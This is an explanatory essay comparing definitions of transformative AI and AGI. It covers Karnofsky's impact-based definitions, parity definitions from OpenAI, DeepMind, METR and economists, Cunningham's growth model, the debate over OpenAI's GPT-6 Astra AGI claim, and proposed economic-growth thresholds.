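# Defining transformative AI: matching human experts in every domain, or economic impact of the same scale

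## Transformative AI as AI with the impact of an industrial revolution

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change in human life comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky gave the term this meaning in 2016, when he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He wanted a name for AI with consequences large enough to make it a philanthropic priority. Other researchers now use it alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. AGI is defined by what a system can do, while transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world.

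A system can have the economic impact of an industrial revolution without matching human experts in every domain. Suppose an AI cannot fit a boiler, nurse a patient or mind a toddler, but does most other jobs about as well as the people who hold them, at a tenth of the cost. Whether it counts as transformative depends on which definition is used.

The machine that cannot fit a boiler does not meet one well-known standard. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest whose definition of AGI required, roughly, AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The paper stresses that this requirement is well above "cheap but uneven AGI", which fairly describes the machine. The same machine would probably qualify as transformative AI under the definition Karnofsky wrote at Open Philanthropy seven years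 earlier.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arrived at the term while considering which causes Open Philanthropy should fund. Open Philanthropy judged a cause partly by its importance, meaning how many people it affects and how deeply, and was willing to back improbable outcomes if the stakes were high enough. In US policy it had considered reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For some causes, Karnofsky proposed a more demanding standard, which was whether any development in the field could compare with the most significant developments in history. He thought that usually none could, but that AI was an exception, and he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more.

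He roughly defines transformative AI as AI that "precipitates a transition" at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a detailed definition with three alternatives, any one of which is enough for a system to count as transformative.

One alternative covers AI systems that could, without human help, do everything human scientists need to do to develop some other technology, provided that people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the required scale. Karnofsky required the ability to do this research unaided in order to distinguish such systems clearly from the AI of 2016. He did not expect them to work alone, and thought that people and machines together might well go faster.

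Another covers AI systems that could perform, unaided, the tasks that made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or over half of total world wages, or both, at a cost in the same range as employing people. Fixing the date keeps the threshold from moving. If the test used current wages, tasks would drop out of the wage bill as machines made them cheap, and the threshold would shift each time AI came near it. The jobs and wages measures can also give different results, because pay is far higher in rich countries. An AI that could do only well-paid desk work might cover half of the world's wages but not the jobs of most of the world's workers. Since meeting either measure is enough, an AI could qualify without being able to do the work of boiler fitters, nurses or childminders.

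The remaining alternative is that a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to drive such a transition directly. In the alternative about science, AI only helps to invent the technology that drives the transition.

Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but he noted that neither strictly implies the other. An AI could meet the alternative about paid work by being able to do half the world's work, yet cause no revolution because laws forbid its use or employers are slow to adopt it. AI could also cause a revolution in a way that none of the alternatives describes. It might make human scientists ten times as productive without ever being able to replace them, or it might contribute through a dozen separate technologies, none of which was the main driver. The detailed definition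 is therefore a set of likely signs of transformative AI. It is most useful for judging at a given moment whether transformative AI has arrived, which is partly why Karnofsky offered it.

### Why he made the term looser than AGI

Karnofsky compared his term with three existing ones. The definitions he cited differ in the range of tasks they cover, the standard they set and whether they mention cost.

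| Term | Range of tasks | Standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (Nick Bostrom) | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly exceeds human performance | Not mentioned |
| AGI (Wikipedia's wording in 2016) | Any intellectual task a person can do | Performs it successfully | Not mentioned |
| High-level machine intelligence | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical person | Not mentioned |
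| Transformative AI, the alternative about paid work (Karnofsky) | Most full-time jobs of 2016, or over half of world wages | Performs the tasks unaided | Same range as employing people |

He meant transformative AI to be, for the most part, the least restrictive of these terms. Anything that fits one of the others would probably satisfy at least the alternative about paid work. The possible exceptions involve cost, shown in the last column. A machine that matched people in most professions but cost a thousand times their wages would be a high-level machine intelligence, but it would be too expensive to satisfy that alternative.

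The definition is loose enough to include systems whose impact comes from a few areas. Karnofsky imagined an AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, speeding up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. He also imagined one that accelerates a single important field but is limited elsewhere, and one that makes mass surveillance cheap by taking over the labour of interpreting data. He was less sure that the last would count, and said it would depend on the details. None of these cases requires consciousness or emotion. A transformative system may also lack many human abilities, as long as the ones it has are enough to change the world in major ways.

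He gave two reasons for including such cases in the term. First, the benefits and risks of a lopsided system might differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. Second, his view of how soon transformative AI might come depended on there being many routes to it, and a definition that demanded the full range of human abilities would have excluded the routes that do not require reproducing most of what a human brain does.

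### How large the industrial revolution was

A comparison with the industrial revolution is only as clear as the reader's idea of how big that revolution was. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, tried to measure its size in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* He looked for aspects of human well-being that scholars have estimated as far back as 1000 BCE, and settled on six measures: life expectancy at birth, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, the energy each person captures per day (as food, fuel and materials), war-making capacity, and the share of people living in a democracy. He used war-making capacity as a proxy for technological power in general, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods.

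All six lines are nearly flat for millennia, then bend sharply soon after 1800. World GDP per person, in 1990 international dollars, stayed between about 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800. It reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000, more than thirty times its highest level before 1800. Global life expectancy probably stayed between 25 and 30 years before industrialization. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak.

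The early data in these series are sparse. Muehlhauser drew pre-industrial life expectancy as a gently rising line because the evidence allows little more, and his figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of West and East. He found no long-run data on happiness or the quality of social life. He also assumed that the industrial revolution caused the bend, but warned that this is quite plausibly wrong. Most of these doubts don't change the conclusion that the rise was large. If the early GDP figures were too low by half, the rise would still be more than fifteenfold.

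Nothing else in recorded history had a comparable effect on these measures. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed nearly 10% of the world's population, yet it left no lasting change in any of the trends. He also cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, less than a tenth of the gain since the industrial revolution. The agricultural revolution may have been comparable, but it happened before written records, so he could say little about it. In practice, the industrial revolution is therefore the only benchmark for transformative AI.

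The industrial revolution's effect on incomes looks modest as an annual growth rate but is large when compounded. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a popular account of the research behind that year's economics prize, incomes in Britain and Sweden hardly grew from the early 14th century to the early 18th, although inventions continued throughout. Over the past 200 years they have grown by around 1.5% a year, which compounds to almost a twentyfold rise. Growth of nearly 2%, which many industrialised countries have sustained, doubles incomes within a working life.

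The beginning was even slower. British labour productivity grew by less than 1% a year between 1780 and 1860, and steam power added little to growth before about 1830. The change was revolutionary because growth, once it had started, did not stop. This makes "comparable to the industrial revolution" a harder test to apply than it looks. The phrase specifies a scale but not a speed, and it could refer to the eventual thirtyfold rise or to the change in trend that led to it. Someone looking back on the coming century might agree that AI had transformed it but be unable to say in which decade.

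### Three levels of transformation

Many people have used "transformative" for much smaller changes. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. He suspected that this was partly because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a far smaller change. On his charts, the supposed second and third industrial revolutions are minor compared with what followed the first. Karnofsky has also varied his wording. He later explained "transformative" on his blog, Cold Takes, as bringing people into a "new, qualitatively unfamiliar future", which keeps the idea of a radical break but drops the historical comparison.

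Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone (2019) thought that the ambiguity of the term "transformative AI" made it harder to forecast AI's effects or even to discuss them. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, they compared Karnofsky's definition with three others. Allan Dafoe had written of AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, without saying what makes a change radical. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe, much like Karnofsky, had compared AI's long-term effects with the industrial revolution. Michael Horowitz had used the term for AI that goes beyond a narrow task, such as playing a video game, but stops short of superintelligence. His definition covers a wide range of systems and does not refer to their effects. Meanwhile, Deloitte, the Brookings Institution and the White House were describing AI as already transforming finance, business or the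 world.

They began their remedy with what all transformative changes have in common, which they took to be practical irreversibility, meaning that no group could undo the change, however determined, knowledgeable or well resourced it was. For example, nobody could now abolish electricity without a catastrophic loss of life, because hospitals and trade depend on it, nor could anyone return warfare to its state before nuclear weapons. Transformative changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they reach) and extremity (how large they are).

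They used these dimensions to define three levels. *Narrowly transformative AI* could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. *Transformative AI*, in their usage, could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A broad rise in productivity would be one sign of it. *Radically transformative AI* could shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

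Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "radically transformative AI" for what Karnofsky calls transformative AI, and "transformative AI" for the level below it. A forecast that transformative AI will arrive by a certain date could therefore mean AI with an impact like that of electricity or like that of the industrial revolution, and the gap between the two is very wide on Muehlhauser's figures. Karnofsky also allowed that surveillance might drive a transition on the largest scale, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone used it as an example of the narrow level, which wider use of the AI of their day might already reach. They granted, though, that surveillance could have a much larger impact if it made authoritarian rule hard to dislodge.

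Their highest level, radical transformation, is directly relevant to the machine that cannot fit a boiler. They expected this level of change to come from AI that can perform the majority of economically relevant tasks, whether as a single human-level intelligence or as a collection of separate services. They also pointed out that no single technology has ever produced a change of that size. Steam power is the best candidate for the industrial revolution, but historians dispute how much it mattered by itself. AI may be an exception because it is a method that yields many technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. But this also means that the abilities of any one system may be a poor guide to AI's overall impact.

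### Ability and effect, potential and realised impact

The *Transformative AI* entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, uses AGI and superintelligence to refer to capabilities, and transformative AI to refer to effects on human well-being through the economy, state power or international security. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms, similarly separates terms for the form advanced AI takes from terms for the changes it causes in society. It finds that the latter suit people who study AI's consequences, because they avoid arguments over whether any single system is fully general and connect AI to historical precedents. But observers may be able to apply them only in retrospect, once AI has spread through the economy, which is too late for a regulator who wants to act beforehand.

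That objection applies most strongly to definitions that require the effect to have happened. Karnofsky's rough definition reads this way, since AI has to precipitate a transition to count. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone included "potential" in all three of their levels because nobody can be certain in advance what a system will lead to. Open Philanthropy took a position between potential and outcome. It explained that when it spoke of transformative AI within a few decades, it meant that developments in AI might by then have more or less "locked in" an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, even if most of the impact was still to come. It compared this to 1810, when the effects of the industrial revolution may already have been close to guaranteed but few of them had arrived.

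In Muehlhauser's figures, world GDP per person was 300 in 1850, less than 5% of its level in 2000. A definition that required realised impact would therefore have excluded the industrial revolution ninety years after its usual starting date. A definition based on potential impact could be met sooner, but nobody can observe potential directly. Judging whether a system could transform the economy if people used it widely requires a theory of how economies respond to cheap labour of a certain kind, and economists disagree about that.

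AI meets a *parity definition* only by matching people, or human experts, in all or nearly all tasks. The contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered used a parity definition with an added condition on cost. AI meets an *impact definition* by having, or being able to have, an effect of a stated size, even if there are tasks it cannot do. Karnofsky's rough definition is an impact definition. His alternative about paid work has elements of both. It compares machines with workers, as a parity definition does, but over only half of the economy, and he chose it because he thought that half would probably be enough for a major economic transformation.

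An AI that cannot do some jobs, such as fitting a boiler, fails a parity definition once there are too many of those jobs to overlook, however much it saves on the others. Under an impact definition, the jobs it cannot do matter only to the extent that they limit its total effect.

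## Matching humans in every domain

All parity definitions compare machines with people, but they differ on how much human work AI must cover and which people it must match. The comparison goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud, writing about nanotechnology and international security, described systems that would rival the human brain and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a person's intelligence. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, quotes him in its short guide *AGI*, alongside later authors who also compare AI with people but on mostly different terms.

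### The definitions in use

For its 2023 contest, Open Philanthropy defined AGI as, roughly, AI that people can train quickly and affordably to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". The organisers added that the term was hard to define precisely, that their real concern was existential risk from AI, and that they welcomed entries about related ideas such as transformative AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still read the definition strictly. They thought neither self-driving vehicles that replaced every paid driver nor language models that read and write as well as people would meet it.

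OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR also quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is much weaker than "nearly all", though "outperform" is a little stronger than "match". The charter does not mention cost or specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours worked or wages. METR itself uses "AGI" to mean AI that can take over almost all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, including difficult projects that last months.

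Google DeepMind's researchers have used several definitions of AGI. A 2023 paper from the company set out five levels, from "emerging" systems, which match unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "superhuman" ones, which outperform every skilled person. Shane Legg, who co-founded the company and co-wrote the paper, later described his own scale from minimal to full AGI in *The arrival of AGI* (2025), an episode of the company's podcast. StationLM's *Google DeepMind*, a set of notes on the podcast, quotes him defining minimal AGI as an AI agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do".

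Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, has a more demanding definition. In September 2026 he, Legg and James Manyika of Google launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Their launch essay defined AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test". Researchers would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Neither a typical person nor most physicists could do that.

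The ARC Prize foundation, which sets puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines, puts more emphasis on learning. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Economists have set the most demanding standards. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, define transformative AI as a suite of algorithms that allows unaided machines "to perform every economically valuable task better than humans". They regard this as somewhat harder to achieve than AGI because it requires wide economic applicability. They also quote Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution as if it expressed the same idea, but Karnofsky thought that AI able to do about half of the world's paid work would probably be enough. Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, goes further in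 his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*. He defines AGI as the ability to do "every task that any human can do", which includes rare skills, and manual work if the AI has a robot to control.

| Definition | Tasks | Human standard | Cost | Physical work | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's contest | Nearly all valuable tasks | Not specified | Roughly human cost or less | Included | Not specified |
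| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than people | Not specified | Not excluded | Highly autonomous |
| METR | Vast majority of non-physical work | Experts | Not specified | Excluded | None, since AI automates the work |
| DeepMind's levels | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Unskilled people to all skilled people | Not specified | Excluded | Not specified |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Kinds of cognitive tasks people typically do | Typical people | Not specified | Excluded | Not specified |
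| DeepMind Institute | All cognitive capabilities | The human brain's full range | Not specified | Excluded | Not specified |
| ARC Prize | Any skill a person can acquire | People's efficiency at learning | Not specified | Not excluded | Not specified |
| Growiec and Prettner | Every economically valuable task | Better than people | Not specified | Included | None |
| Cunningham | Every task | Anyone who can do it | Not specified | Included, through a robot | Not specified |

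Only the contest's organisers include cost in their definition. Without that condition, a machine that did a nurse's job for a million dollars an hour would count as matching the nurse, although no hospital would use it. Whether a definition includes physical work matters just as much. A machine that cannot fit a boiler or nurse a patient could satisfy METR's definition but would fail the economists' definitions.

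None of these definitions uses a team as the standard, although much valuable work needs one. No individual can build an airliner, and an AI that could do every task any one person can do might still be unable to coordinate the thousands of tasks involved. Growiec and Prettner come closest to covering this, because full automation of labour would have to include management.

Only one of the definitions requires deployment, and only as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders interpret it. They argued that the contest's systems would have to be in use at scale by 2043. They reasoned that AI could endanger humanity either by one extraordinary act, such as designing a lethal virus, or by doing ordinary work in bulk. The organisers' criteria of cost and competence at ordinary jobs would be irrelevant to a single act, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that the organisers meant bulk work, which requires deployment.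 But the organisers wrote of what AI "can" be trained to do, and a system can be capable of a job that nobody has yet given it. Growiec and Prettner's definition explicitly requires only capability, since its machines would fully automate labour "if implemented".

### How one task can decide the matter

In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 equally valuable tasks, an AI that could do 999 of them would not meet a definition that requires every task. It would meet one that requires most tasks, as would an AI that could do only 501. The threshold for "nearly all" depends on who is using the phrase, but 999 ought to be enough.

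AI can become able to do most tasks decades before it can do all of them. If it masters 100 of 1,000 tasks each year, it will be able to do most of them early in the sixth year and all of them at the end of the tenth. But if the last task takes another thirty years because it needs a robot hand as sensitive as a person's, a definition that requires every task will be met thirty years later, since it depends on the hardest task, while the date for most tasks stays the same.

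This strictness makes it easier to show that AI has not met the definition. One clear failure is enough, so nobody has to decide what share of work counts as "most" or how to weigh a surgeon's tasks against a cleaner's. But success is much harder to establish, because there is no complete list of human tasks to check, and people would probably stop looking for failures long before they had tried everything.

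The better argument for a strict definition is economic. If people must still do some essential tasks, those tasks may limit output, however cheap everything else becomes. Requiring AI to do every task rules out this limit and makes the economic consequences easier to calculate.

### What growth would look like if AI replaced all labour

Cunningham begins with 100 million AI workers, each able to replace a person. He bases the number on a forecast that roughly that many chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 will exist in 2030. He assumes that the number then doubles every year, which he considers conservative, and for simplicity puts all the AI workers in the United States. The country also has about 170 million human workers, so doubling only the AI workers would increase the total workforce by a little under 40% in the first year. By the fifth year, AI workers would far outnumber people, and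 the workforce's annual growth would reach about 90%.

He puts this workforce into a standard model of production known as Cobb-Douglas:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machinery, L is labour, and A is total factor productivity, which measures how much output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour. The exponent on L reflects workers' share of income, which is about two-thirds. Cunningham writes that doubling labour would raise output by a third each year, but the formula gives a rise of about 59%, since 2^(2/3) is about 1.59. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because higher output pays for more capital, and once capital grows as fast as labour, output also doubles every year.

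Productivity would also grow faster. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, long-run productivity growth is proportional to growth in the number of researchers. If research labour grew by 100% a year instead of 5%, productivity would eventually grow twenty times as fast. Cunningham expects this to continue until the economy runs short of things nobody can make more of, such as land and minerals. In his model, output doubles in a year, whereas the growth that followed the industrial revolution doubled incomes within a working life.

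Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion with smaller numbers. They argue that once machines can do every essential task, growth comes from accumulating computers and robots rather than from making human workers more productive. They expect output growth to rise towards the long-run rate at which computing power has accumulated, 20–30% a year. That is about ten times the historical growth rate of the world economy but far less than an annual doubling. The two estimates differ almost entirely because they assume different rates at which the machines multiply.

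Cunningham's calculation also assumes that one chip can do the work of one person, which his definition does not require. If each AI worker needed 1,000 chips, the same hardware would run only 100,000 workers, and reaching 100 million would take ten years of doubling. A system could therefore do every human task and still have little effect on growth for a decade. The economic conclusion follows from the definition only if the definition includes cost.

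### Cunningham's answers to objections

Cunningham considers a scenario in which businesses take decades to adopt the technology. Each year they close only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output, a rate that would halve a fixed gap in twenty years. Potential output doubles annually, so by the fifth year it is 32 times its starting level. Closing 3.5% of the gap then adds about as much output in one year as the whole economy produced at the start. Soon afterwards actual output is also nearly doubling every year. The arithmetic is right, but Cunningham assumes that potential output grows independently of actual output. Building chips and power stations uses actual output, so slow adoption could also slow the doubling.

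He replies similarly about regulation, arguing that laws holding back growth of this size would have to become much tighter than today's, and that the rewards for evading them would grow every year. This is plausible for software that a company can run in another country, but less so for medicine or construction, where regulators control what happens at a particular place.

Other objections concern how much intelligence is worth. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that people are already near the limits of intelligence, and the economist Tyler Cowen has pointed out that IQ is only loosely related to wages. Cunningham answers that his calculation adds workers of ordinary ability, not brilliant ones. He was once persuaded by a different objection, that online labour is already cheap and companies buy little of it, which suggests that making it free would change little. He now thinks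 that this reflects the quality of the labour on offer, since many people do well-paid jobs entirely over the internet.

People might also keep preferring services from other people even when machines provide them equally well. Cunningham accepts that this could preserve jobs for teachers and therapists and increase workers' share of income, but output of everything else would still double each year. He adds that for 200 years consumers have mostly moved the other way, from local musicians to recordings and from local furniture-makers to catalogues.

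He answers the objection that production has bottlenecks by arguing that if some step still needs a person, AI cannot yet do everything a person can, so AGI has not arrived. This follows from the definition of AGI, so no evidence about the economy could overturn it. But it also means his argument applies only to a world with no such steps. The argument gives good reason to think that complete parity with humans would be sufficient for an economic transformation, but no reason to think it is necessary.

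Cunningham may underestimate how much it matters whether AI surpasses people in all tasks or only most. He is puzzled by a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts expected rapid AI progress by 2030 to raise economic growth between 2025 and 2050 by only about 1.5% compared with slow progress. He thinks the survey's "rapid" scenario is close to his definition of AGI, but it describes AI that surpasses people in *most* cognitive and physical tasks. Experts who believed that the remaining tasks would hold back growth could accept his whole calculation and still give those answers.

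### No single person would pass

A human should be able to pass a test of human-level ability, but nobody can do every task that some human can do. A heart surgeon, for example, is unlikely to fit a boiler as well as a heating engineer. Cunningham's definition combines the abilities of everyone alive, so a single system that met it would have a wider range of skills than any person in history. This is closer to what most writers mean by superintelligence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains that independent critics of the AI companies keep moving the threshold for AGI in this direction.

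George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes how people came to confuse a system's generality, the range of things it can do, with its level, how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, believes AGI arrived with those models. By this standard, a general system counts as AGI even before it becomes competent. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who adopted the term AGI when the field was unfashionable, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point" and that machines were always likely to pass it.

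The objection is persuasive if AGI is supposed to describe a mind like ours, but weaker if the question is whether machines can replace human labour. Employers hire different people to perform surgery, fit boilers and translate poetry. AI that replaced the workforce would need the same range of skills, but it could also consist of specialised systems. Growiec and Prettner allow for this by defining transformative AI as a suite of algorithms. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) similarly suggests that AGI may come as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model.

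Comparing all AI systems with all workers, or one system with one worker, is therefore reasonable, but requiring one system to match everybody is misleading. The practical drawback of comparing all systems with all workers is that a collection of systems has no release date, so there may be no day when anyone could announce that AGI had arrived.

### The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI made such an announcement, or nearly did, when it released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has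 arrived".

Huang was not a neutral judge. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February and had supplied the chips that trained Astra, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he had already made the claim in March, so his standard for AGI did not depend on Astra.

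A week after the release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) examined both men's statements and found that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web reports instead that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it gives that definition as systems generally smarter than humans, which is not the charter's wording. Brockman's own remarks fit the society's account better. At the briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to another reporter quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that it had not happened like that.

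Since there was no definition to apply, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. Astra's results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the ability to use a computer. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which both test practical work by AI agents. No one had tried some of the proposed tests on Astra. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, the society had only evidence from earlier GPT models.

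The society also raised the question of which system deserves the credit. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The result is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, so it would count towards a definition like Growiec and Prettner's, which covers a suite of algorithms, but not towards a claim about Astra alone.

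The result that attracted the most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize recorded 62.7% for Astra with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's earlier reasoning between steps. With the second set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other to see how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed.

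These games come close to measuring what ARC Prize means by AGI, and Astra matched human efficiency by the foundation's count of actions. ARC Prize still declined to call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world lacks. Astra also cost more than human testers. Its run at 99.9% cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The same money would have bought nearly 1,500 human attempts.

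Astra falls short of the stricter definitions. OpenAI built it to work inside software, and nobody has shown it controlling a robot to fit boilers or nurse patients, so it fails Cunningham's definition and Growiec and Prettner's. It fails the contest's definition for the same reason, unless "nearly all" valuable tasks can exclude most manual work. The DeepMind Institute's founders wrote that month that current systems still failed at some basic tasks, which rules Astra out under their definition too. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is very likely right, but a system could double the world's output and still be unable to do something that any eight-year-old finds easy.

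It is less clear whether Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, the most favourable of the economic definitions. Legg doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own standard, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of his interview with the *Financial Times*. The report gives that standard as most economically valuable *cognitive* labour. The word "cognitive" is not in the charter's definition, and adding it makes the definition much easier to meet by excluding physical jobs, yet Legg still doubted that Astra met it. The scores give his view some support, since a system that fails more than half of the tasks on AutomationBench is not obviously outperforming people at most work. But no benchmark samples the whole economy, and the charter does not specify how to measure "most".

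At the other extreme, anyone who agrees with Agüera y Arcas that generality is enough would say that AGI arrived years before Astra. Astra therefore qualifies easily under one definition, arguably under another and not at all under several more, even when people agree about what it can do.

Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and did nothing he could not do himself, but that it was faster and he was getting more done. A parity definition does not count that extra output.

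## Economic impact as the test

An impact definition counts Goertzel's extra output if enough other people make similar gains. Karnofsky compares the impact to that of the industrial revolution but gives no figure for how much is enough. Several researchers and one chief executive have since proposed figures, most for how fast the economy grows and one for how much human work AI takes over.

### The proposed thresholds

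Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Karnofsky's at Open Philanthropy, set the best-known threshold in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She estimated that growth in gross world product, the combined output of every country, had risen from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. She defined transformative AI as software that would cause another tenfold acceleration. The world economy now grows by roughly 2–3% a year, so growth would have to reach 20–30%. Tom Davidson repeats that range in Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*.

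Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. It therefore sets a threshold for potential impact, and slow adoption cannot disqualify a system. The 20–30% growth figure played little part in her forecast. According to a summary of the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she mainly estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain. She assumed that many copies of such a model would have the required effect. Her report therefore provides little evidence about which abilities a system would need to produce growth of 20–30%.

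Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the top of Cotra's range to define "explosive growth". World output, adjusted for inflation, must exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year. Comparing output with its previous peak excludes recoveries. An economy that shrank from 100 to 70 and then rebounded to 95 in a year would have grown by 36%, but it would still be below its earlier peak.

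Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has a lower threshold. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Satya Nadella* (2025), that "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%", and called companies' own announcements of AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He suggested 5% after inflation for developed countries. He thought their current growth of about 2% might be zero after inflation, but the usual growth figures are already adjusted for inflation, so the increase he was asking for is smaller than he implied. Patel pointed out that 10% growth in a world economy of about $100 trillion would mean an extra $10 trillion of output each year.

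METR also lists a definition that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly share, under which AGI is AI that generates $100 billion in profits. That is 0.1% of world output, so a company could reach it without any visible change in economic growth. The definition therefore measures commercial success rather than transformation.

According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) blog summary, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, defines transformative AI as AI that increases growth in total factor productivity by at least three to five times the historical averages. Total factor productivity is the A in the Cobb-Douglas formula that Cunningham used, so it excludes growth from adding workers or machines. The threshold is imprecise because "at least three to five times" leaves open whether three is enough, and because the historical average depends on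 the country and period.

It is also much lower than Cotra's. Suppose that the historical average is 1% a year and that AI raises it to between 3% and 5%. Output would grow faster than productivity, because a richer economy also builds more capital. If the number of workers stays constant and capital grows as fast as output, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives

output growth = productivity growth + ⅓ × output growth

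so output grows 1.5 times as fast as productivity, or by 4.5–7.5% a year. That would be extraordinary for a rich country but is still less than Nadella's 10% for the world.

A productivity threshold could fail to detect explosive economic growth. Growiec and Prettner expect growth of 20–30% a year to come from accumulating computers and robots. RAND, a research organisation, attributes growth in labour productivity to better-skilled workers, more capital per worker and total factor productivity. Economists using that method would attribute much of this 20–30% growth to capital, especially if capital's share of income rose. World output could therefore double every three years while total factor productivity grew much more slowly.

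Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) propose the remaining threshold in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which defines transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in 50% or more of economically useful work. They acknowledge that researchers had not agreed on how much transformation should count. Their threshold resembles Karnofsky's alternative about paid work, except that "replacing" suggests AI has taken over the work, not merely that it could.

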